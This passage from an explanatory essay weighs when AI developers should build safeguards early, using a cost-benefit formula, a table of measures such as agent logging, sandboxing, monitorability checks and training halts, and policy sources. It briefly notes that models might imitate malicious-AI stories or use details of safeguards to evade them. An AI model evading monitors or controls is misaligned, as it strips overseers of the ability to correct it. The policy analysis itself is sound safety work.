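Acting early can go wrong. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Many would now rather remove it, because stories about malicious AI might give a model a role to imitate, and details of planned safeguards might help it evade them. A company that had promised to include such data would have committed itself to making its models less safe.

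Rules can also have unwanted effects. Shah dislikes requirements to finish tests before each release, because release schedules are tight and the requirement gives testers an incentive to choose quick tests. Brookings' concern about limited resources also applies, since a researcher preparing for a distant danger isn't working on a present one.

A simple calculation helps to decide what can wait. Suppose a safeguard costs C, and the company will need it at some point. If the company builds it now, there's a probability v that the design will still work when the danger arrives. Otherwise the company has to pay for it again. If it has no working safeguard ready, there's a probability q that the danger comes first and causes harm H. Building early is cheaper on average when

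v × q × H > (1 − v) × C.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives before a company that waits has built it. If the design has only a 25% chance of still working on future models, building early makes sense when the harm would exceed $300 million. If it has a 90% chance, the threshold drops to about $11 million. LeCun's objection therefore applies most to safeguards that depend on how future models work, and least to those that would be useful for almost any model. The case for building early is weaker if the company might never need the safeguard.

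| Measure | Use with present models | What could make it a waste |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping full records of agents' reasoning and actions | Investigators can work out what happened | Very little |
| Isolating tests and limiting permissions | Contains ordinary mistakes too | Very little |
| Reporting incidents quickly and letting outsiders check | Other companies can fix the same weakness | Nobody acts on the reports |
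| Measuring the monitorability of each new model | Shows when a monitor needs replacing | The measure stops tracking the danger |
| Research on judging work beyond human ability | Some help with code that is hard to check | Progress stalls, or the methods don't carry over |
| A long halt in training | Gives other safeguards time to catch up | The danger is far off, or rivals carry on |

People can support the measures in the upper rows without believing that a takeover is imminent. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* observes that someone can reject the prediction and still accept the precaution. Several of the measures match the principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which asks developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call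 for better tools for measuring safety. These would also help people who favour waiting, because their plan depends on noticing when the current limits no longer hold.

A long halt depends more on a forecast than any other measure does, so the case for waiting for more evidence is strongest there. But governments can prepare for a halt without ordering one. They would need the legal power to stop a training run, inspectors who could confirm that it had stopped, and some agreement with other countries. Arranging these could easily take more than a year, and by then, at the current rate, models would be handling tasks more than eight times as long as they do now.
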